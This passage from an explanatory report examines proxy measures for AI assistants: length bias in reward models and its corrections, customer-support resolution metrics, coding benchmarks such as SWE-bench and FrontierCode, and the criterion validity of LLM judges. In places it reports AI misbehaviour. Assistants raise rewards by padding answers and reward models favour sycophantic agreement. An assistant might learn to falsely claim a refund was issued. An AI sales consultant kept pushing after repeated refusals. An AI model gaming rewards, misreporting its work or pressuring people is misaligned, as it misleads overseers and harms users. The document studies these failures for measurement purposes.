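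ODIN relies on a linear correlation, but the effect of length need not be linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiMi-RM, which uses a small second model to estimate the shape of the effect. The method starts with an ordinary, biased reward model and trains the second model to predict its reward from the length of each answer alone. In the paper's data, the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes falling slightly. A straight-line penalty strong enough for the short answers would therefore take too much off the long ones. FiMi-RM then trains the reward model further to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time, because the curve changes as the reward model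 does.

Both papers report accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. These figures show how often each reward model picks the longer answer. If people preferred the longer one in a share $p$ of pairs, and the reward model's accuracy is $a_L$ on those pairs and $a_S$ on the others, then

$$\text{share of pairs in which it picks the longer} = p\,a_L + (1 - p)(1 - a_S)$$

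| Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN*'s data: ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | about 78% |
| *ODIN*'s data: ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | about 73% |
| Zhao and colleagues' data: ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% |
| Zhao and colleagues' data: ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues' data: FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% |

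People preferred the longer answer in 58% of Zhao and colleagues' pairs. Their model, FiMi-RM, picks the longer answer about as often, and its overall accuracy is only slightly lower than the ordinary model's (69.8% against 70.1%). In *ODIN*'s data, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, but ODIN picks it in 73%, even though its score is almost uncorrelated with length.

A likely reason is that ODIN measures the correlation across answers to many different prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 6 and 7 to two short answers to a factual question, and 5 and 6 to two essays written for another prompt. Even if the longer answer in each pair gets the higher score, scores do not rise with length across all four answers.

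Zhao and colleagues used the corrected reward models to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained assistants on them. With FiMi-RM's labels, an assistant based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 174 tokens per answer instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate over the starting model was 62.2% instead of 58.6%.

Users sometimes ask for a specific length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that fine-tuned models often fail to follow explicit length instructions. They train the reward model to separate people's preferences about an answer's meaning from the prompt's length requirements. The reward model can then prefer a 50-word summary when the user wants 50 words without preferring short answers in general.

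### Penalties during training

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and change the reward that the assistant receives. Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here $N$ is the maximum desired length and $\sigma$ is a running standard deviation of the rewards. The reward doesn't change for an answer of length $N$, rises by $\sigma/2$ for an answer half that length, and falls by $\sigma$ for an answer twice that length.

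They also tripled the KL penalty (which keeps the assistant closer to its starting point), excluded answers above a length limit from training, and rescaled rewards by their running average and spread. The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary RLHF. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Countermeasure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
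| None | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

Every run that worked ended with a lower reward than ordinary RLHF. But these reward models scored answers largely by length, so a shorter answer would lose reward even if it was just as good. The win rates are therefore more informative. On WebGPT, rescaling made answers 44% shorter and barely lowered their win rate with simulated annotators. On RLCD, every countermeasure clearly lowered the win rate, including the stronger KL penalty, which didn't shorten the answers. The failed runs suggest that the assistant had few ways to raise its reward other than writing longer answers.

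*ODIN* reports similar results. A stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length, but the assistant also improved less. A length penalty gave better results at a given length, but the split reward model did better still. Such penalties are therefore a reasonable first step for a developer who can't retrain the reward model, but the developer has to find the right strength by trial and error.

### Reward models that penalise long answers

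A correction can go too far. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that earlier methods made reward models less accurate by ignoring people's legitimate reasons for wanting longer answers, and proposes adjusting the effect of length to each query. Zhao and colleagues concede that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero, since people often value detail.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current reward models can still identify a correct answer when its length changes. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then wrote a wordier version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct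 one is concise or verbose. The table shows how often five reward models scored each version of the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the paper's correction.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
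| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, often picks the correct maths solution when that solution is verbose. It does no better than chance when the solutions are similar in length, so it was mostly choosing the longer text. Developers trained the four newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and these models often choose a concise wrong solution over a verbose right one.

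Fein and colleagues call this over-correction. That is plausible, but the Llama model may also have introduced mistakes or confusion while tripling the length of its solutions, which would justify lower scores. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, the newer models' scores still rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), so their bias against long answers may be confined to certain kinds of text, such as padded maths.

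The correction requires no retraining. Before a reward model puts out its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over verbose solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the direction $p$ that encodes verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The score can then no longer depend on this direction, so the same step works whether the model had been rewarding or penalising verbosity.

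For AllenAI's model, the gap between concise and verbose solutions shrank from 25 points to about 6, and the model did no worse on the concise ones. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the change was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa lost its length bias but, as the table shows, still had no skill at maths. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Other surface features

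After a score is corrected for length, an assistant may still raise it in other ways. Fein and colleagues found that putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer made the reward models 22.6 points less likely, on average, to score that answer above an incorrect one. Removing a direction for hedging nearly eliminated this penalty.

The method failed for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models still favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement usually reduced justified agreement as well. In maths, AllenAI's model favoured mistaken users' answers more often after the change (88.7%, up from 75.6%). When the user was right and the model had been wrong, it favoured the user's answer much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). Agreeing with the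 user is often right, so the reward model's internal signal for agreement overlaps with its signal for correctness.

Leaderboards have needed further corrections. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and sentiment to the Arena's style features as newer models became more emotionally expressive. Each correction covers only a feature that someone has already noticed and measured.

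### Tests with right answers

Even a well-corrected score is a proxy, and most of the evidence for these methods comes from other preference scores. Dubois and colleagues checked their method against Chatbot Arena votes, and *ODIN* relies mainly on GPT-4's choices. Zhao and colleagues' main result is a length-controlled win rate, which uses one length correction to evaluate another. This is a concern because *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of model performance.

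On tests with checkable answers, the gains are small. At matched lengths, assistants trained with ODIN scored about 34.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, against about 33.8% for those trained with an ordinary reward model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two were nearly equal. On a test of about 540 prompts with instructions that a program can check, FiMi-RM raised the share of prompts on which the Qwen assistant followed the instructions from 17.4% to 19.0%. The difference is about nine prompts and could be due to chance.

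In the most direct test, Fein and colleagues had a small model write 64 solutions to each of 807 maths problems and had each reward model choose one. Their length correction raised the average share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. An earlier method, which corrects for length across all prompts together, lowered the average to 61.2%. On another set of prompts, that method had almost eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward, but it had slightly strengthened the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which is the one that matters when a reward model chooses between them.

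## How can task resolution be measured, and how can that measure mislead?

A program can check an assistant's answer to a maths problem against the correct one. When a customer asks a support assistant about a late parcel, the company has no correct answer to check against, so it has to infer from what it can observe whether the assistant solved the problem.

Companies measure task resolution in five main ways, and the results can differ widely. Suppose an assistant handles 100 conversations. It solves the customer's problem in 55 of them, and 25 of those customers say so while 30 leave without a word. It fails in another 25. Of those customers, 12 leave silently and give up, 8 leave silently and phone the company two days later, and 5 complain that the answer was useless and then leave. The assistant passes the remaining 20 customers to a human agent.

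| Measure | Share counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Customer confirms | 25% |
| Customer confirms or falls silent | 75% |
| Containment | 80% |
| Containment, with no repeat contact within a week | 72% |
| LLM judge that accepts half of the silent failures | 65% |
| Problems actually solved | 55% |

### Confirmation and silence

What the customer says is the most direct sign of success. For Fin, Intercom counts a reply such as "Ok thanks" or "That helped" as a confirmed resolution. SparrowDesk, a smaller seller, also waits 24 hours to see whether the customer writes again.

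Counting the resolutions that customers confirm leaves out people who were satisfied but didn't say so, and includes people who said thanks before trying the advice. A company can raise the number of confirmed resolutions by asking "Did that help?" more often, or by asking before the customer has had time to test the advice. Intercom's delay experiment showed that the speed of a reply can also change the number.

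Most customers don't say whether their problem was solved, so sellers also count silence as a resolution. Intercom records an "assumed resolution" when a customer doesn't reply to Fin's last answer within 24 hours. In Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, sessions that time out can count as "Resolved implied", according to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*.

Intercom acknowledges that this measure counts a frustrated customer who just leaves as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. The business using Fin pays $0.99 for that resolution, but Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. The charge presumably stands if the customer phones instead.

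Intercom records a resolution if a customer disappears after Fin guesses at an answer, but not if the customer disappears after Fin asks a clarifying question. The rule is sensible, since a question can't have solved anything, but it means that Intercom can earn money only from the guess. Nothing suggests that Intercom tunes Fin to exploit this. But a developer who trained an assistant on this count would be rewarding it for guessing, and early guesses were associated with failure in Laban and Hayashi's split conversations.

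### Containment and repeat contact

Ada's help page *Understand and improve your bot's automated resolution rate* describes containment as a quick way to see what share of conversations did not go to a human agent. Containment ignores what happened in the conversation, so customers who complained and left count as successes. It is also the easiest measure to game, because a company can raise it by hiding the button for reaching a human agent. Zendesk, which also sells customer support software, has a stricter category for conversations that contain a real request, no attempt to reach a person and a final message that the assistant understood. Zendesk warns that even these can include customers who gave up or were unhappy with the result.

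Sellers increasingly say that containment is the wrong goal. In *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI* (Nicole, 2026), a Zoom product head recalls that about a year earlier, many customers measured only containment. But Zendesk has recently moved its headline figure, the automated resolution rate, closer to containment. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (Zendesk, 2026) explains that the rate used to include only "verified" resolutions, for which Zendesk has further signs that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Since May 2026, it has also included "contained" resolutions, in which the assistant handled a real request without human involvement or follow-up.

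For a business with 35 verified and 15 contained resolutions per 100 conversations, counting both kinds would have raised the resolution rate from 35% to 50% with no change in the assistant. Zendesk told customers to expect a rise, displays the two kinds separately and bills only for verified resolutions. It recalculates up to two years of past data so that charts stay consistent, but targets that teams set under the old definition are now much easier to reach.

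Repeat contact can show what happened after the conversation. Fini's *Resolution rate*, a seller's glossary entry, counts a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't follow up or reopen it within a set period. In the example, this catches the eight people who phoned, if the company links their calls to their chats. Such linking isn't automatic. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* says that Zendesk treats one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. The measure still misses people who give up, and it can count a satisfied customer who returns with a new question as a failure.

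The resolution rate also depends on how long a company waits before counting a case as resolved. Zendesk criticises rivals for counting a case as resolved when a customer asks about a refund and is told only that refunds take 5–7 business days. That customer can't know for a week whether the money will arrive. Intercom waits 24 hours, and Zendesk's own advanced product checks chat conversations two hours after the first message by default. A company can improve its rate by shortening the wait, but to find out whether refunds arrived, it has to wait at least until they are due.

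### A model reads the transcript

An LLM judge can read every conversation and assess whether the answer dealt with the request. Zendesk uses one to verify resolutions before it bills for them. Ada has a model count a conversation as resolved only if the assistant's replies were relevant, accurate and safe and no human took over. Ada's newer version of this measure excludes spam and conversations that contain only a greeting. A good judge would reject the vague reply about refunds, which would be counted as a resolution if the only test were whether the customer stopped replying.

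In a customer story published by OpenAI, Ada reports that its judge agreed with a human reader 80–90% of the time. At 85%, the two disagree on 15 conversations in 100. If the judge wrongly marks all 15 as resolved, it overstates the resolution rate by 15 points, but if its errors are split evenly in both directions, they cancel out. A company can estimate the error by having people audit a sample.

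However, the human reader also sees only the transcript. "I have issued your refund" looks the same whether or not the payment went through, so the judge and the reader can agree and both be wrong. An assistant trained to satisfy such a judge might learn to claim success even when it has failed, much as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to write wrong programs that evaluators approved.

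These definitions matter more when the seller charges by the resolution, as Intercom, Zendesk and SparrowDesk do. Under Intercom's rules and price, the business in the example would pay for 75 resolutions, or $74.25 before any monthly fee. Twenty of those customers still had their problem, so the price per problem solved is $1.35 instead of $0.99. Charging per resolution still gives the seller more reason to solve problems than charging per message would, but it also gives the seller a reason to define "resolution" broadly, so buyers should read the definition as carefully as the price.

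### Issues resolved per hour

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) gives an example of a sounder measure. This field study covers 5,172 human support agents at a large company that sells business software. An AI assistant suggested replies during their chats with customers, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare the change in performance among agents who had it with the change among those who didn't have it yet.

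Their main outcome was the number of issues an agent resolved per hour, which depends on both speed and success:

$$\frac{\text{issues resolved}}{\text{hour}} = \frac{\text{chats}}{\text{hour}} \times \text{share of chats resolved}$$

An agent who finishes 3 chats an hour and resolves 80% of them resolves 2.4 issues an hour. If the agent rushes through 3.5 chats an hour and resolves only 65%, that rate falls to about 2.3, although a count of chats alone would show an improvement.

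Access to the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The average alone would have hidden that the best agents had little to gain.

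The measure works well here because it records the agents' results rather than how often they used the assistant. But it relies on the company's own records of which issues were resolved, and agents could inflate it if they could choose easy cases. The assistant was introduced gradually rather than in a fully randomised experiment, so other differences between the groups could have affected the result. It was also built on an early GPT model, so the size of the effect may be different today.

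### Checking the end state

When an assistant can issue refunds or change bookings itself, a program can check what it did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents in simulated shops and airlines. A language model plays a customer with a particular request. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written company policy and uses software tools to look up and change records. A program then compares the database with the state it should be in if the agent acted correctly.

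For example, a customer might want to exchange a keyboard for a quieter one and get the difference in price back on the original card. The agent passes only if the database shows the right keyboard, the right refund and no other changes, so it can't pass by announcing a refund it never made. If the customer also needed information, such as the total refund, the program checks that the agent's replies contain it.

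*τ-bench* also measures reliability by running each task several times and estimating the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. This consistency matters to a business that handles the same request thousands of times a month.

End-state checks can fail too. For some of the airline requests, the policy forbids what the customer wants, so the correct final database is the same as the original. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The check also doesn't measure whether the agent was rude or took forty messages to make a simple exchange.

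A company can similarly use its own records, for instance to confirm that a promised refund went out. But in a live conversation, nobody has written down the correct final state in advance, so if the records show a $40 refund, somebody still has to decide whether the customer was owed that amount.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Success in programming tasks is usually measured by running tests on the finished code. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and the tests that already passed still pass.

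OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

First, many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the benchmark's other problems, so the 59.4% applies only to these hard ones.

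The second reason is that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and human-written fix when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A model could therefore score higher by remembering more, without being a better programmer.

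OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have the same overly strict tests, while others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

A project may not want a fix even if it works. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this with four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked them to review 296 fixes by five AI models as they would any other contribution, and to decide whether to merge each one into the project's main code. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a fix.

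The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline to account for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score is 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when the tests did.

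Some rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. METR also assumed that the tests rarely reject good fixes. It found only one problem where they did among the 27 it checked, but OpenAI's audit suggests that this is much more common among hard problems. If so, the true gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is somewhat smaller than METR's figure.

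### Writing down what maintainers want

A maintainer can't review every answer from every new model, so Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a reusable test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any of these "blocking" criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

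One task is to write a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user currently sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will move. This solution would pass a test of the program's output, but it fails the maintainer's criteria.

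FrontierCode also checks the tests that the agent writes by running them on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes without the fix can't show that the fix worked.

The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one place and closely related code has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. The table shows four models' scores on the previous and new versions, each at its best reasoning setting.

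| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from about 10 points on the old version to about 28 on the new one. Stricter criteria may have exposed differences that the old version missed. But the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average, so the table can't show how much of the drop is due to a lack of thoroughness.

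FrontierCode is still a proxy for a maintainer's decision about whether to merge. Language models grade some of the criteria, and an agent could satisfy every criterion and still do something the task's writer hadn't thought to forbid. To reduce this risk, task writers try to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, and to write a good solution that fails. Merged code can also cause trouble months later, so a merge is not the final outcome either.

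### The cost of a successful task

A business also wants to know what each success costs. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar argues that the price of tokens is a poor guide to this. She recommends dividing the full cost of the work, including employees' time, reviews and repeated attempts, by the number of tasks that met the required standard.

Suppose a company can use either of two models for a task. An employee checks every result, and each check takes three minutes and costs $2. The company discards results that fail.

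| | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Model cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Review cost per attempt | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per success | $3.50 | $2.67 |

The cheaper model costs a quarter as much to run, but each success costs about 31% more because the employee spends so much time checking failures. If a program could check the work for free, the cheaper model would also cost less per success, at $0.17 compared with $0.44 for the more expensive one. The two models cost the same per success when each check costs $0.50.

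OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells expensive models and published the scorecard a week after releasing GPT-5.6. The arithmetic is still sound, and Friar says the cheapest model in the range may be best for simple, frequent work. But buyers should use their own success rates rather than a seller's benchmark results.

Friar also suggests sorting results into three groups: ready to use, needs correction, and needs escalation, which means a person has to finish the work. This is more informative than a single success rate, because a model that gets 60% of tasks right and makes small mistakes on the other 40% may be worth more than one that gets 70% right and leaves 30% for someone to redo.

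All these figures depend on what counts as success. Friar's example of success for an engineering team is a code change that passes its tests. If maintainers would reject half of those changes, as in METR's study, the more expensive model's $2.67 per success becomes $5.33 per change they would accept. A lenient standard makes every model look cheaper, and errors the reviewer misses also count as successes.

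### Advice and learning

Some tasks have no final state that everyone would accept as success. For instance, a finished exercise doesn't show that the pupil has learned anything. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) measured both performance on exercises and learning in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes.

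The ordinary chatbot raised students' marks on the practice exercises by 48%. In a later exam without AI, those students scored 17% lower than students who had practised without a chatbot. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127% and made no significant difference to exam results. Someone who looked only at completed exercises would have concluded that both chatbots helped students learn. A later test without the assistant measures learning much better, though it takes longer and requires the student's cooperation.

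Resolution is harder to measure for advice because people want different things from it. Suppose two people ask whether to take a job in another city. One goes, one stays, and a year later both are content, so neither choice was the one correct final state. A developer could count how many users reach a decision, but an assistant optimised for that count would push hesitant people to decide too soon.

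A developer can ask users at the start what they want from the conversation, such as a list of risks or a draft letter to an employer, and check whether they got it. This covers only the help that users could describe in advance. A developer can also ask people weeks later whether the advice was useful. Luck affects these answers, since someone may follow good advice and still be laid off, so one person's reply is weak evidence about the assistant. Comparing replies from thousands of users randomly assigned to two versions of the assistant would average out the luck, if enough of them answer.

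## How should a proxy be tested and monitored against the outcome?

Good outcome measures, such as a check that a refund arrived or an exam taken without the assistant, are often too slow or expensive to use for every decision. Developers therefore keep using proxy scores and need to know how well each one predicts the outcome, which psychologists who design tests call its criterion validity. The usual check on an LLM judge instead measures only whether its ratings agree with those of people who read the same answers. The judge and the readers may both rate a conversation as excellent even though it didn't help the customer.

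### Quality scores and sales at a matchmaking service

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, compared quality scores with payments at a large Chinese matchmaking platform. Parents message a consultant about finding a partner for their adult child, and can buy a service that costs from ¥469 for a month to ¥1,688 for a year. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read 60 conversations with human consultants and gave each seven scores from 1 to 5. According to the platform's payment records, 25 of the conversations led to a sale.

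| Quality score | Correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to wait) | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation so far | 0.018 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 0.272 |

The average predicted sales less well than the best single score, because it mixed informative scores with uninformative ones. The judge may have measured memory perfectly well, but a good memory had little to do with whether the parent bought anything. A more accurate judge would therefore not help much, while different weights might. (The paper calls its average equally weighted, but the weights ranged from 5% to 20%. With truly equal weights the correlation was 0.230.)

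With only 60 conversations, the gap between 0.368 and 0.272 could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it was. The highest of seven correlations also tends to be partly due to chance. Sales are also far more common in the sample than on the platform, where only 319 of 59,316 conversations, about 0.5%, had a verified sale. If successful and unsuccessful conversations differed in pacing by as much across the whole platform as in the sample, the correlation there would be only about 0.06. A score so weakly correlated with sales might help compare two groups of thousands of conversations, but it couldn't predict whether a particular parent would pay.

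Chen and colleagues then gave pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, which raised the average's correlation with sales to 0.351. That probably overstates the improvement, because although an earlier pilot had suggested these weights, 0.351 was the best result among six sets of weights the researchers tried on the same 60 conversations. They then ran a stricter check four times, choosing weights using 45 conversations and testing them on the other 15. The correlation averaged 0.294, against 0.179 for equal weights. The chosen weights did better in three of the four rounds, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

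The pilot shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. Across its 14 conversations, the average quality score was higher without a sale (2.70) than with one (2.48). But the pilot mixed human and AI consultants. Humans made all three sales and the AI made none in ten conversations, so the pilot mostly compared AI with humans. The AI remembered what parents had told it, which raised its score, but in six of its ten conversations it kept selling after the parent had refused at least three times. Among the 60 conversations with human consultants, those that led to a sale scored higher (2.82 against 2.46). Nobody has yet checked whether the scores predict sales by the AI, which is the system the platform wants to evaluate.

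It is also unclear whether good pacing leads to sales, because the judge read whole conversations, including the parents' replies, and a parent who already wants to buy makes any consultant look well paced. Chen and colleagues suggest scoring only the start of each conversation to see whether that score predicts how the rest goes. Changes to the AI's instructions later raised its pacing score from 1.60 to 2.70, but the researchers did not test whether its sales also rose.

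A sale may not benefit the client. Human consultants routinely hurried parents by suggesting that the offer was scarce, and some elderly buyers paid on impulse late at night. Half of the conversations that led to a sale showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. A score that predicts sales well might therefore reward pressuring clients. A better outcome measure for the family would be whether the son or daughter met somebody suitable.

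### What past experiments can show

Comparing existing conversations is a poor way to predict what a change will do, as the padding example showed. Past A/B tests are better evidence because each one measures a particular change's effect on the proxy and, if the company waited long enough, on the outcome. If the changes that raised the proxy most also raised the outcome most, the proxy is probably a good guide to the next change.

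Comparing users can give the opposite result from an A/B test. People with a lot of work send an assistant more messages and are also more likely to renew their subscriptions, so message counts predict renewals. But vaguer answers would also raise message counts and would probably lower renewals. An A/B test avoids this mistake because it assigns users at random. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden differences between users can make a proxy overstate the long-term benefit of a change. In the worst case, engagement rises while retention falls, which is the surrogate paradox described earlier.

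Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, worked out how to use such a record of past tests. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its observed effect in a new test and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This equals

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\text{variance of the noise}}{\text{variance of the true effects}}}}$$

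Here $\rho$ is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the outcome. The noise is the error in one test's estimate of the effect on the proxy, and its variance halves when the number of users doubles.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose metric A has a $\rho$ of 0.8, but in a small test its noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects. Metric B has a $\rho$ of 0.5, and its noise variance equals the variance of its true effects. A's quality is 0.8/√9, or 0.27, and B's is 0.5/√2, or 0.35, so the metric with the lower $\rho$ is the better proxy. In a test with ten times as many users, A's quality rises to 0.60 and B's only to 0.48.

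Estimating $\rho$ directly from the observed effects can mislead, because the same users supply both the proxy and the outcome measurements. If one group happens to include more enthusiasts, both measurements will look better for that group, even if the change did nothing. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, while the noise had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. Correlating the observed effects directly would give about 0.53. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model that uses the known noise in each test to estimate the variation in the true effects.

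One study compared proxy metrics across 307 A/B tests of a large recommendation system. One existing metric gave a statistically significant result in 37% of tests but often disagreed with the long-term metric. Another agreed with it much better but was significant in only 6% of tests. A weighted combination of three metrics, with weights that depended on the size of each test, scored 0.302 on the study's measure of proxy quality, compared with 0.258 for the best single metric.

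Even 0.302 is modest. If effects follow a normal distribution centred near zero, as the paper assumes, the combination's observed effect would have the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% by chance. Many of those tests involve effects too small to matter, and the sign is more reliable when the observed effect is large, but a small rise in such a proxy is weak evidence on its own.

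The method also needs many past tests that resemble the next one. Even without noise, a correlation of 0.5 across ten tests has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, while across 307 tests the interval is about 0.4 to 0.6. A large platform can use this evidence, but a start-up with only ten tests learns very little from it. Past changes to button colours also don't show much about what happens when a developer retrains the model.

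### Predicting a late outcome

The surrogate index, a method by Athey and colleagues, combines several early measurements into a forecast of a late outcome. The team takes old data in which both are known and fits a model that predicts the outcome $Y$ from the early measurements $S$ and from facts about users before the change, $X$:

$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s,\, X = x]$$

In a new A/B test, the team calculates this prediction for every user and compares the averages of the two groups.

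Suppose a company knows from last year's data that customers renew 60% of the time if the assistant solved their problem on the first visit, 40% if it needed a second, and 25% if it failed. In a new test, the new version raises the share of customers whose problem is solved on the first visit from 60% to 64% and lowers the share whose problem isn't solved from 25% to 21%. The share who need a second visit stays at 15%. The predicted renewal rate rises from 48.25% to 49.65%, so the company can forecast a gain of 1.4 points without waiting a year for the renewals.

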